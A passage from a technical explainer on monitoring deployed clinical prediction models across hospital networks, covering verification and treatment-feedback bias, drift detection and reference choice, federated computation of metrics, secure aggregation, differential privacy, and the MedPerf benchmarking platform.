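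Some outcomes never arrive, because the model's flags influence who gets the definitive test. Statisticians call this verification bias. Take the earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which the model flags 80 of the 100 sick and 90 of the 900 healthy, and suppose that doctors order a biopsy for everyone flagged but for only one in ten of the other 830. They find the 80 flagged cases and about 2 of the 20 missed ones, so sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%. If true sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, they find 60 flagged cases and about 4 of the 40 missed ones, so apparent sensitivity drops only to 60/64, or 94%.

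If the doctors chose the one in ten at random, the site can count each missed case they found as ten and recover the true figures on average. The estimate will be rough, because one more missed case in the sample adds ten to the total. Tests that combine a few labels with many predictions, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), can make better use of such samples.

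### When a useful alert looks wrong

If staff give fluids after an alert predicting low blood pressure and the pressure doesn't fall, nobody can tell from the record whether the model was wrong or the treatment worked. Van Calster and colleagues point out that developers fit such models to data from patients treated without them, so successful use can make the predictions inaccurate.

The effect can be large. Suppose that the 100 sick patients in the example of 1,000 would all deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat everyone flagged, including 80 of the sick patients, and prevent half of those 80 deteriorations. The record then contains 60 deteriorations, 40 of them in flagged patients. Recorded sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%, and the positive predictive value is 24% instead of 47%.

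In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how treating flagged patients can lower a model's measured performance. They took a published model that uses hospital records and altered the outcomes as if doctors had successfully treated more of the patients it flagged. As the share treated and the success rate both approached 100%, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, although the model's predictions had not changed.

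Feedback can also hide a real decline. If the model in the example of 1,000 patients deteriorates to a true sensitivity of 70%, and staff lose trust in it and stop responding to alerts, recorded sensitivity rises from 67% to 70%. In a network, two hospitals with identical patients could report 67% and 80% because only the first acts on the alerts. A coordinator who compared the raw figures would investigate the first hospital, even though the model is helping patients there.

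Feedback sometimes makes a model look better than it is. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, give the example of a hospital that is more likely to readmit emergency patients the model previously rated as high-risk. They also warn that staff may consult a model only for difficult cases, and that this may change over time.

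### Measuring a model that changes care

The statistically cleanest remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random selection of patients and measure its performance on those patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may harm them once staff rely on the model.

A site can also monitor only patients who received no additional treatment, since nothing altered their outcomes. This biases estimates of sensitivity and the AUC, because untreated patients mostly have low scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the approach can work for calibration if the site compares patients with the same predicted risk. For example, the site checks whether about 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. The share of patients at that risk who went untreated does not affect this check.

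This is valid if, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment. Doctors often break this condition by treating the patients who look sickest. The method can still detect a change in risk if the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 20% of patients with a 20% prediction would have the event if none were treated, but only 15% of the untreated ones have it because doctors treated the worst cases. If that gap stays at 5 percentage points, a rise from 15% to 20% among the untreated means that the underlying risk for all such patients has risen from 20% to 25%.

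Feng and colleagues tried the method on a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm for the fixed version of the calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version that the team kept retraining stayed well calibrated. The method's weakness is that it needs untreated high-risk patients. When doctors trust the model more, they leave fewer of these patients untreated, so detection takes longer.

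The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring procedures in simulations of a readmission model. Doctors in the simulations saw each patient's risk and could schedule an early follow-up appointment. The procedures combined three criteria with two sources of data:

- Average predictive values: the share of high-risk predictions followed by readmission, and of low-risk predictions followed by none, must stay above set limits.
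- Predictive values by subgroup: the same shares must stay above limits in each listed subgroup.
- Overconfidence: predicted risks must not be more extreme than true risks, beyond a small tolerance, in any subgroup.

The data came either from ordinary practice or from a trial that assigned follow-up partly at random. For the predictive values, the procedures used weights to correct for treatment. If only a quarter of high-risk patients go without follow-up, each of those patients counts as four. These weights become unstable when nearly every high-risk patient gets follow-up, which is most likely when the model is accurate and doctors trust it. The check for overconfidence needs no weights, but with data from ordinary practice, it still assumes that the recorded information accounts for how doctors choose whom to treat.

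The team simulated a sudden rise in risk in twelve settings. Monitoring the uncorrected figures was the fastest method when the whole population changed, partly because deployment alone had already lowered the recorded predictive value, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Of the corrected methods, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful. Randomising follow-up sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected the larger group without follow-up, because it left fewer patients in that group. A network could therefore start with non-randomised data and avoid the ethical difficulties of a trial. It would first have to check that the model is well calibrated in every subgroup, because otherwise an alarm may reflect a fault that was there from the start.

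These procedures test for a change without estimating its size. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that does estimate it:

true positive predictive value = recorded value − (effect of the model on the event rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example of 1,000 patients, the model lowered the event rate from 10% to 6%, an effect of −0.04, and flagged 17% of patients. The corrected value is 0.235 + 0.04/0.17, or 0.47, which is correct. But nobody observes the 10%, so Ansari and colleagues infer it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it than before the model was in use. Their simulations recovered the true performance closely, but the simulated doctors and patients followed the method's assumptions. In a real hospital, an unrecorded reason for treating some patients would bias the estimate.

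Their derivation also shows that the number of missed cases needs no correction. If the model influences care only through its alerts, patients it does not flag have the same outcomes as they would have had without it. In the invented network, missed cases among patients over 80 rise from 10 to 30 a month no matter how well staff treat flagged patients. Each site can report its missed cases together with its number of unflagged patients. The missed-case figure still depends on case mix, and it would be wrong if doctors became less careful with patients the model had rated as safe.

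### Signals that need no outcomes

Inputs and outputs are available as soon as the model runs, but the Clalit and mammography cases showed that the size of an input shift is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes reproducing an observed fault in older data with known outcomes and measuring the harm there. Clalit's investigators did something similar when they reran their model with corrected enzyme values.

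Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that looks for tumours in microscope images. Three hospitals with the same scanner served as the reference, and two hospitals with other scanners supplied new images. Four measures of input shift all flagged both new hospitals, but the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. By one of the measures, the shift was larger at the hospital where the AUC rose, at about 270 times normal variation compared with 130.

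The model's outputs distinguished the two hospitals better. The predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, indicating low confidence, at the hospital where performance fell, but stayed well separated at the other. Guan and Zhou conclude that falling confidence tracks falling performance, but their evidence comes from only two new hospitals, and a model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence.

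The largest hospital study of this approach, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Its model used 91 inputs to predict, once a day, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector compared the distribution of the model's outputs, not its inputs, between two sets of patients. It used MMD, one of the two standard tests that Singh and colleagues compared with SHIFT. In artificial tests, applying MMD to the outputs had worked better than the alternatives.

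The detector flagged differences between community and academic hospitals and between patients from different admission sources. At one hospital it also flagged changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). It did not flag differences between men and women, or two hospitals' upgrade of their troponin test for heart damage. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but with a two-week moving window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

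Checking against recorded deaths showed that the flagged changes harmed performance, and more for some patients than others. The AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system with the change in BNP testing, and by 0.11 for cancer patients with the change in D-dimer testing. When a model developed in community hospitals was used in academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but rose by 0.07 for younger patients.

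This is good evidence that monitoring outputs can reveal changes that matter, including some that nobody would have listed in advance. However, the detector could not tell harmful changes from harmless ones, so the team needed the outcomes to do that. The study also simulated deployment on records from one shared collection. A network could run the same comparison inside each hospital, but small hospitals might struggle because, when the team used alarms to decide when to retrain the model, testing 1,000 encounters at a time gave the best results.

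Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, a method meant to ignore harmless shifts. It trains a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of the model, all consistent with the training data. On new patients, it measures how often the most divergent version disagrees with the main model, and raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the values seen on reference data. The versions should agree where the training data were informative and diverge where the model is extrapolating. A hospital can run the monitor without the training data, but the developer has to build the model with this special layer. The mathematical guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of shift.

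No method of this type can detect a pure concept shift, because the model's outputs and the disagreement between its versions don't change if the mix of inputs stays the same. With EuroSCORE, an output monitor might have detected the rising estimates, but only recorded deaths could show that actual risk had fallen.

### Agreement with clinicians and with other models

Sites can easily record how often clinicians accept a model's result, and an NHS pilot measures agreement between clinicians and AI. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer gives an independent opinion, but one who sees the answer first may follow it, so high agreement can then be a sign of too much trust. Agreement can fall because new staff have joined or because doctors have become better at spotting the model's mistakes.

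A product's answers can be compared with those of other models instead of a clinician's. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a commercial detector of brain bleeds against five independently built models. The system needs only the product's answers, so a hospital can use it without the company's help. On nearly 3,000 scans, low agreement was a useful warning when the product had reported a bleed, but when it had reported none and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit. The five models also performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups, so low agreement in one group may reflect their weakness rather than the product's. All six models may agree on a wrong answer if they were trained on similar scans.

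### Choosing the reference

The reference can describe the whole network or a single site, and it can stay fixed or move with recent data. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) compared five schemes in a simulation. Their model uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They treated four data sources as four hospitals, inserted artificial drift into the model's outputs, and tested each batch of outputs against the reference. They did this for all 27 combinations of three drift strengths, three durations and three batch sizes.

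In the results table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and sensitivity is the share of drifted batches that raised an alarm. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Scheme | Reference | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Network-wide; all sites' outputs tested together | 0.912 | 0.551 | 0.927 | 0.671 |
| Global | Network-wide; each site tested separately | 0.632 | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.723 |
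| Site | The site's own earlier data | 0.746 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.774 |
| Production | The site's first batch after deployment | 0.756 | 0.657 | 0.799 | 0.685 |
| Adaptive | Network-wide at first, then increasingly the site's own | 0.713 | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.743 |

Central monitoring had the highest precision, with few false alarms, but the lowest sensitivity. It missed 45% of the drifted batches, as expected when stable sites dilute the drift at others. Testing each site against the network-wide reference caught 90% of the drifted batches but also raised alarms on 35% of those that had not drifted, presumably because a site that has always differed from the average looks as if it has drifted. Site-specific references avoid both problems, and Rafael-Palou and colleagues had expected them to do best.

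The ranking is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence of how the schemes would perform in a real network. The injected drift was abrupt and covered 20% to 50% of each series. If only one batch in 50 had drifted, only about 11% of the site-specific scheme's alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Results also varied widely between runs, and the study did not measure whether the drift harmed performance.

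Two of the four sources had only 11 and 14 reference cases. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. By the usual formula, with 11 reference cases the gap must reach about 0.4 to be significant, however many new cases the site collects. With the largest source's 171 reference cases, a gap of about 0.1 is enough if there are many new cases.

A small reference weakens tests of performance too. The signal of 6.7 for the invented network's patients over 80 holds only if the old sensitivity of 0.90 is known exactly. If the reference were a single month with 100 positive cases, its chance error would reduce the signal to 4.7. With a year of reference data, the signal would be 6.4.

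Comparing a site with its own past also has a serious limitation, because it can't reveal problems that were there from the start. If the model has missed 30% of one hospital's older patients since it was installed, the comparison will show no change and trigger no alarm. The network therefore needs a minimum standard for every site and subgroup as well as a test for change.

### How a moving reference absorbs slow drift

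The adaptive scheme suits a new site that has no history. It computes the reference as

reference = λ × network-wide distribution + (1 − λ) × site's distribution

The weight λ starts at 1 and shrinks as the site's data accumulate. The scheme updates the reference only after a batch that raises no alarm, to keep drifted data out of it. This protects against a sudden change, but a slow change can pass the test in every batch and gradually become part of the reference.

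The same thing can happen with error rates. Suppose sensitivity for the invented network's patients over 80 falls by one percentage point a month, from 0.90 to 0.70 over 20 months. After each month without an alarm, the coordinator moves the reference a quarter of the way towards the latest result. Apart from chance variation, the reference is then never more than 4 points above the current level. That is only about 1.3 standard errors of a month's result, so most months would look normal. Comparing each month only with the previous one would be worse, because the expected gap would be just one point. If the coordinator kept the original reference of 0.90, the gap would reach 20 points.

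Rafael-Palou and colleagues injected only abrupt drift, so their favourable result for the adaptive scheme does not address this weakness. A simple safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the original reference and test against both the frozen and adaptive references. When a lasting change, such as new scanner software, makes the frozen copy obsolete, people should check confirmed outcomes and then decide whether to replace it.

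### Language models

Language models that draft clinical notes or answer patients' questions are harder to monitor because their output has no single error count. Two different summaries of the same hospital stay can both be good, and a bad one may omit a drug, invent a diagnosis or use a stigmatising phrase. It is also unclear what baseline to compare the models with. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models were not trained for one clinical task in one population, so a hospital cannot assume that their performance will decline as its patients become less like the training data. Their behaviour may change for other reasons, such as a new prompt, outdated knowledge or an unannounced vendor update.

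Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring shared capabilities, such as summarising, translating or extracting information, instead of each task separately. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded consultations and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each. The hospital has to combine their reports to see that the model omits facts when the input is too long. Shortening the input fixes the problem in all three tasks.

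Combining tasks has the same statistical benefit as combining sites. If reviewers check 100 outputs from each of the three tasks a month, and the share with a serious omission rises from 2% to 4% in each, the signal is 1.4 for each task alone and 2.5 for the three together. Combining tasks also carries the same risk as combining sites, so the hospital should keep a separate count for each task.

Human review is too slow to cover every output. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen the outputs and that people review the ones it flags. Hospitals would have to check the second model regularly against human experts, and an update to it could be mistaken for a change in the model it monitors. Staff edits and acceptance rates are easier to collect, but they are ambiguous in the same way as any measure of clinicians' agreement.

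Under one proposal, hospitals using the same language model could monitor it together without sharing data if they all record its use in a standard format, such as the log entries that Noori and colleagues designed. The proposal has not been tested, and its proponents expect that very high-risk uses will still need separate monitoring.

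## Computing network performance from site summaries

Once the sites have agreed what to measure and what to compare it with, the coordinator calculates the network's performance from the numbers they send. For measures based on counts, this takes only addition. Other measures compare patients at different sites, so the coordinator can only approximate them. Privacy protection complicates both kinds of measure because it can make even a simple count too coarse or noisy to use.

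### Counts add up, but ratios do not average

The four counts in a site summary are the true positives (TP, sick patients flagged), false negatives (FN, sick patients missed), false positives (FP, healthy patients flagged) and true negatives (TN, healthy patients not flagged). The coordinator adds up each count across the sites and uses the totals to calculate sensitivity as TP/(TP + FN), precision (also called positive predictive value) as TP/(TP + FP), and F1 as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

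Averaging the sites' own performance measures, weighted by each site's number of patients, usually gives the wrong answer for the network. Suppose two sites have 1,000 patients each. At site A, the model flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 10 of the 900 healthy ones. At site B, it flags 5 of the 10 sick patients and 45 of the 990 healthy ones. The average of the two sites' sensitivities is 70%, but the model flagged 95 of the network's 110 sick patients, so its actual sensitivity is 86%.

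| Measure | Site A | Site B | Average weighted by patients | From summed counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Weighting each site by its number of patients gives the correct accuracy for the network, because accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. The denominator of sensitivity is the number of sick patients, so the correct weights are 100 and 10. Precision should be weighted by the number of flagged patients. A site that sends these denominators with its rates might as well send the counts, since they can be calculated from the two.

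Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, measured how large such errors can be. They trained models on three classification datasets and two datasets of solar power output, dividing each dataset among four participants. They then compared the average of the participants' results, weighted by sample size, with the result from the combined data. The largest gap was 0.39, for weighted precision on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Weighted precision averages the precision for each class, weighted by how common the class is. The gap in R², the share of the variation in a numerical outcome that a model's predictions explain, reached 0.26 on one of the solar datasets. The gaps were larger when the participants' own results differed more. There was no gap for accuracy or for weighted recall, which is the same quantity as accuracy.

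The CIFAR-10 gap came from a deliberately uneven split, in which participants shared a few classes and each also had one that no other participant had. Hospitals that all see the same two outcomes would probably have smaller gaps. But an error of a few points would be as large as many of the declines that monitoring is meant to detect, and it would change whenever the sites' case mix changed.

FLAM's remedy is to break each measure into components that add up across sites. The sites send the components, and the coordinator calculates the measure once, from the totals. For F1 the components are TP and the sum FP + FN. For R² the formula is

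R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of all true values in the network. Each site can calculate its part of the upper sum alone, but the lower sum requires the network's mean. Stricker and colleagues therefore have the participants establish that mean first. A network could also finish in one round, because Σ(y − ȳ)² equals Σy² − (Σy)²/n, and each site can send its n, Σy and Σy². In their experiments the components gave the same results as the combined data for every measure tested. This holds only if every site runs the same fixed model, so a site summary should also state the model version.

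The coordinator can check calibration in much the same way. Each site sends the sum of its predicted risks and its number of events, and the coordinator compares the expected and observed totals, overall or within bands of predicted risk. Estimating the calibration slope takes several rounds because it requires fitting a regression. In each round, the coordinator sends out trial values and the sites return sums that it uses to improve them, until the values converge.

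The network can also add up each site's comparison with a reference. Each site multiplies its number of positive cases by its own past miss rate to get its expected misses, then reports its actual misses minus its expected misses. In the earlier example of two hospitals whose combined sensitivity rose while both got worse, the first hospital would report 1.5 extra misses for every 100 positive cases in the network, and the second would report 0.5. The total of 2 per 100 is the true decline, which the shift of patients between the hospitals had hidden in the combined sensitivity.

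### AUC within sites and across the network

The AUC is harder to compute because it compares pairs of patients, and the two patients in a pair may be at different sites. Pairs from different sites can also make a useless model look good. Suppose two sites have 100 patients each, of whom 50% are ill at the first and 10% at the second. The model gives every patient at the first site a score of 0.5 and every patient at the second a score of 0.1. It is perfectly calibrated at both sites, but it can't help a doctor at either one decide which patient to treat first. Every pair within a site is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 0.50 at each site.

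Pooling the records gives 60 ill and 140 healthy patients, or 8,400 pairs:

- In 4,500 pairs, the ill patient is at the first site and the healthy one at the second, so the ill patient has the higher score.
- In 500 pairs it is the other way round, and the ill patient has the lower score.
- In the other 3,400 pairs both patients are at the same site, and their scores are tied.

The pooled AUC is (4,500 + 3,400/2)/8,400, or about 0.74. The model appears skilled only because its scores reflect which site has more illness. R² can mislead in the same way, so the pooled result, which FLAM treats as correct, is not always the one that matters to a hospital.

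The pooled AUC can also lead to a false alarm. If the first site began to receive healthier patients, so that only 10% were ill and the model gave every patient there a score of 0.1, the pooled AUC would drop from 0.74 to 0.50, even though doctors at both sites would be no worse off. The network therefore has to report both the pooled and the within-site AUC. The pooled AUC is relevant to decisions that compare patients across sites, such as who gets a bed in a shared specialist unit, and the within-site AUC is relevant to decisions inside a hospital.

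The two differed less in a real example, but the sites varied widely. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) studied a model that predicted death after brain injury in 2,081 patients at 35 European centres. The overall concordance, the AUC adapted to survival times, was 0.80. Half of the centres had values between 0.70 and 0.81.

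The average across centres depended heavily on the weights. Equal weights gave 0.75, and weighting each centre by the apparent precision of its result gave 0.84. One centre with few patients had an unusually low standard error for its size, which gave it a large weight and raised the average. Van Klaveren and colleagues recommend considering a random-effects average, which allows for real differences between centres as well as chance. This gave a mean of 0.77 and a predicted range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new centre. Because that range is so wide, a hospital joining such a network would learn little about its own likely performance from the figure of 0.80.

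Concordance can also be too extreme at small sites, according to *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019). For monitoring, it is safer to fix the weights in advance, so that the average changes only when the sites' results change. If a network accepts changing weights, each site can send its number of pairs and the number that the model ranked correctly, with ties counted as half. The coordinator then divides the total ranked correctly by the total number of pairs. In the example this gives 1,700/3,400, or 0.50.

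### Rebuilding the pooled curve from histograms

To calculate the pooled AUC without individual patients' scores, the coordinator needs to know how scores are distributed among sick patients and among healthy ones. Each site can divide the range of scores into bins and count the sick and healthy patients in each. The coordinator can then add these counts across sites, however much the sites differ.

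In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, suppose there are three bins. The highest bin holds the flagged patients, 80 sick and 90 healthy. The middle bin holds 15 sick and 210 healthy patients, and the lowest holds 5 sick and 600 healthy. The coordinator knows how the model ranked two patients only if they are in different bins. If it counts pairs in the same bin as ties, the AUC is 0.89. The AUC would be 0.82 if the model ranked all of those pairs wrongly and 0.97 if it ranked them all correctly. Finer bins leave fewer pairs whose order is unknown. Sensitivity and specificity remain exact however wide the bins are, as long as one bin edge lies exactly at the model's threshold.

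Xu and Cormode (2026), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, develop this idea and prove how accurate it is. The ROC curve, from which the AUC takes its name, plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against sensitivity and is more informative when the disease is rare. Their method has four steps:

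1. Each site makes one histogram of scores for sick patients and one for healthy patients.
2. The coordinator adds up the histograms.
3. From each total it reads off Q quantiles, the scores below which given shares of the patients lie.
4. It joins the quantiles with a smooth rising curve and calculates sensitivity, the false positive rate and precision at any threshold.

Unlike evenly spaced thresholds, quantiles put more points where the scores are crowded. Xu and Cormode measure the error as the area between the true curve and the estimated one. With Q exact quantiles, this area is at most 1/(Q − 1) for the ROC curve, so 101 quantiles keep the error to 0.01 or less. The error in the AUC cannot be larger than this area.

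Histograms give only approximate quantiles, so the proof must also assume that scores are not too concentrated at single values. The error for the ROC curve is still proportional to 1/Q. The error for the PR curve is too, apart from a logarithmic factor, if there is at least one sick patient for every ten healthy ones. When the disease is much rarer, the bound becomes 1/(Qr), where r is the ratio of sick to healthy patients. A network with one sick patient per 100 healthy ones therefore needs about ten times as many quantiles as a network with one per ten to get the same guarantee.

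In tests on three public datasets with between 33,000 and 581,000 records, about 100 quantiles were enough to bring the area error close to 0.001 for many of the ROC curves and below 0.01 for the PR curves. The method worked even where scores were tightly clustered, as in one dataset where 40% of the negative examples had scores below 0.01. A histogram fine enough for 1,024 quantiles takes only about 32 kilobytes, so data size is not an obstacle. With fewer than 100 quantiles, an older method with evenly spaced thresholds sometimes did better.

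These errors come only from the approximation. Even an exact curve for the invented network's 100 positive patients over 80 would still be subject to the chance variation of a sample that size. Xu and Cormode also assume that every site follows the procedure honestly, but a hospital that wants to avoid an investigation has a reason to bias the curve by sending a false histogram.

### When small counts must stay hidden

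If a small hospital reports one positive patient over 80 in March, a colleague or relative may know who it was, and would learn whether the model missed the diagnosis. Many data owners therefore suppress small numbers. An archived policy of CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare insurance program for older people, bars users of its data from displaying any count of patients below 11, or any percentage or formula that would reveal such a count. If a site hides its number of positive patients over 80 but reports 100 positive patients in total and 90 aged 80 or under, anyone can work out that the hidden number is 10, so the site has to hide a second number too.

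If this rule applied to every monthly site summary in the invented network, all ten hospitals would withhold their count of positive patients over 80, because each has only ten a month. The coordinator would then have nothing to add up. Even if sites combined several months of data, each would take about four months to accumulate 11 misses in this group after the decline, compared with 11 months before the decline. If the coordinator treated hidden counts as zero, the model would appear to miss none of these patients.

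Suppression does much less harm if the sites add up their counts before applying the rule. The network's total of 100 positive patients is large enough to report. The usual ten misses would stay hidden, just under the limit, but the 30 misses after the decline would appear. The sites would need a way to add up their counts without revealing them to anyone.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method for exactly this purpose. In its simplest form, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have missed 1, 3 and 2 patients:

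- The first and second hospitals share the number 57, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 91.
- The first sends 1 + 57 + 20 = 78.
- The second sends 3 − 57 + 91 = 37.
- The third sends 2 − 20 − 91 = −109.

The coordinator adds these up and gets 6, the true total, because the random numbers cancel out. It can't learn anything about any one hospital from the individual messages. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can recover the total even if some sites drop out, as long as enough remain. Xu and Cormode ran their method with such a system, and each site's part of the histogram step took about 1.5 seconds.

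Secure aggregation works for any measure that can be added across sites, including the F1 components, the histograms and the within-site pair counts for the AUC. But the coordinator can no longer see which site is failing. If the model's sensitivity for patients over 80 falls to 0.70 at all ten hospitals, the expected total is 30 missed cases a month. If the model fails completely for these patients at two hospitals and works as before at the other eight, the expected total is 28. The totals are almost the same, but the first case requires action across the whole network and the second requires an urgent visit to two hospitals.

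*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) describes this as a general tension in federated systems. Hiding distributions protects privacy but prevents anyone from inspecting them for faulty batches, uneven labelling or confounding. The paper recommends reporting results and performance changes separately for each site. It also suggests that testing a model on each site's own data may be more valuable than training one across sites, because testing is cheaper and addresses failures at new sites more directly.

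The sites can partly solve this by also adding up the squares of their counts. On average, this sum would be about 111 if every hospital missed three of its ten patients, and about 215 if two hospitals missed all ten. The coordinator would learn that the failure was concentrated, but not at which hospitals. It could then ask for separate totals from smaller groups of hospitals, but each division weakens the protection, and there is no protection if a group contains only one hospital.

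Finding local faults requires separate counts from each site. It may be better to let a coordinator bound by contract see these counts, and to use secure aggregation only for groups so small that their counts could identify someone.

### Differential privacy and the cost of frequent reports

An exact total can still reveal something. If an outsider knows everyone in a group except one patient, the total gives away the last one. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

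P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Including a patient's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most 1.09 times as likely when ε = 1/12, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If one patient can change the count by at most 1, the noise has scale 1/ε and standard deviation √2/ε.

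For a single count with ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is small compared with 20 extra misses. But monitoring requires repeated reports, and each one about the same people reveals a little more. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls this accumulation, known as composition, the most important property of differential privacy. Under the basic composition rule, the values of ε add up. If a network limits its total ε to 1 per year and publishes twelve monthly counts, each count can use an ε of only 1/12, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 12√2, or about 17.

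The decline in the invented network adds 20 misses a month across the ten hospitals. Chance variation in misses has a standard deviation of 3, which gives the signal of 6.7 from the earlier example. With the privacy noise, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 17²), or about 17.3, and the signal drops to 1.2. A coordinator would often see fluctuations this large even when the model is sound.

The network must split the budget twelve ways if the same patient could be counted every month. Most patients are not counted that often, and the network can limit how many monthly counts include each patient. If the limit is one, each patient affects only one count, so each month can use the full budget.

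| Most months in which one patient may count | Standard deviation of the noise | Signal in one month |
|---|---|---|
| No noise added | 0 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 17 | 1.2 |

A limit of one or two months keeps most of the signal. It has to apply across the network, because a patient may visit two hospitals that cannot compare records. It also leaves out some admissions of the patients who come most often, and the model may work differently for them. Overlapping subgroups also use up the budget, because a patient appears in three counts if a network publishes separate ones by age, sex and scanner.

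Reporting less often also saves budget. If a patient may be counted in every period, four quarterly counts can each use 1/4 of the budget, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7. After a full quarter at the lower sensitivity, the 60 extra misses give a signal of 7.8. Adding up three noisy monthly counts would give a signal of only 2.0 for the same quarter. The network would wait up to three months for its first useful number, but it would wait even longer with monthly reports. More refined accounting methods let the privacy loss grow more slowly than the number of reports, in exchange for a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, but they save little when there are only twelve reports.

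The total noise also depends on whether the sites use secure aggregation. If they do, each site can add a small share, so that the total contains just enough noise. Differential privacy is easiest to set up without secure aggregation, but each site then has to add the full amount to its own count. Across ten hospitals with a twelve-way split, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 54 and the signal would be below 0.4, which would hide the failing site.

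Noise affects histograms more than single counts because it enters every bin. Xu and Cormode reduce this effect with nested histograms, which divide wide bins into narrower ones, so that a range of scores can be summed from a few wide bins instead of many narrow ones. Their area errors stayed low at ε = 1 and below, but their datasets had tens of thousands of records, and the noise adds an error proportional to 1/(nε) for each class of n records. For 100 positive patients over 80 and a monthly ε of 1/12, that term is 0.12 even before logarithmic factors, which is too large for a coordinator to detect a fall of 0.05 in the AUC.

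Differential privacy is therefore practical for a few important totals and much less practical for monthly curves in small groups. A hospital that receives a privacy guarantee from a vendor should ask what ε is, what period the guarantee covers and whether it protects a single visit or all of a person's data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, is intended for this kind of assessment.

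### MedPerf and a test at 32 institutions

Hospitals have already evaluated models this way on a large scale. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform that sends models to the data. A committee defines the clinical task, the labelling method and the measures, then supplies three software packages that prepare the data, run the model and calculate the results. Each hospital downloads and checks the packages, then runs them on its own computers, which can be offline during the run. The hospital sends no patient data to the central server, and it sends the results only after approving them.

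Approval protects the hospital, but it also lets the hospital withhold an embarrassing result, so a monitoring network would need to require reporting. The platform's first users complained that the documentation was thin, that they had too little information about the datasets, and that the error logs had too little detail for them to diagnose errors. The developers have since rewritten the documentation. They also hope that a standard agreement will shorten legal negotiations between hospitals, which often take several months.

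The largest test of MedPerf was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The test set had 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents, and 24 of the institutions had contributed no training data. The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes. This is the F1 formula applied to the points of an image instead of patients.

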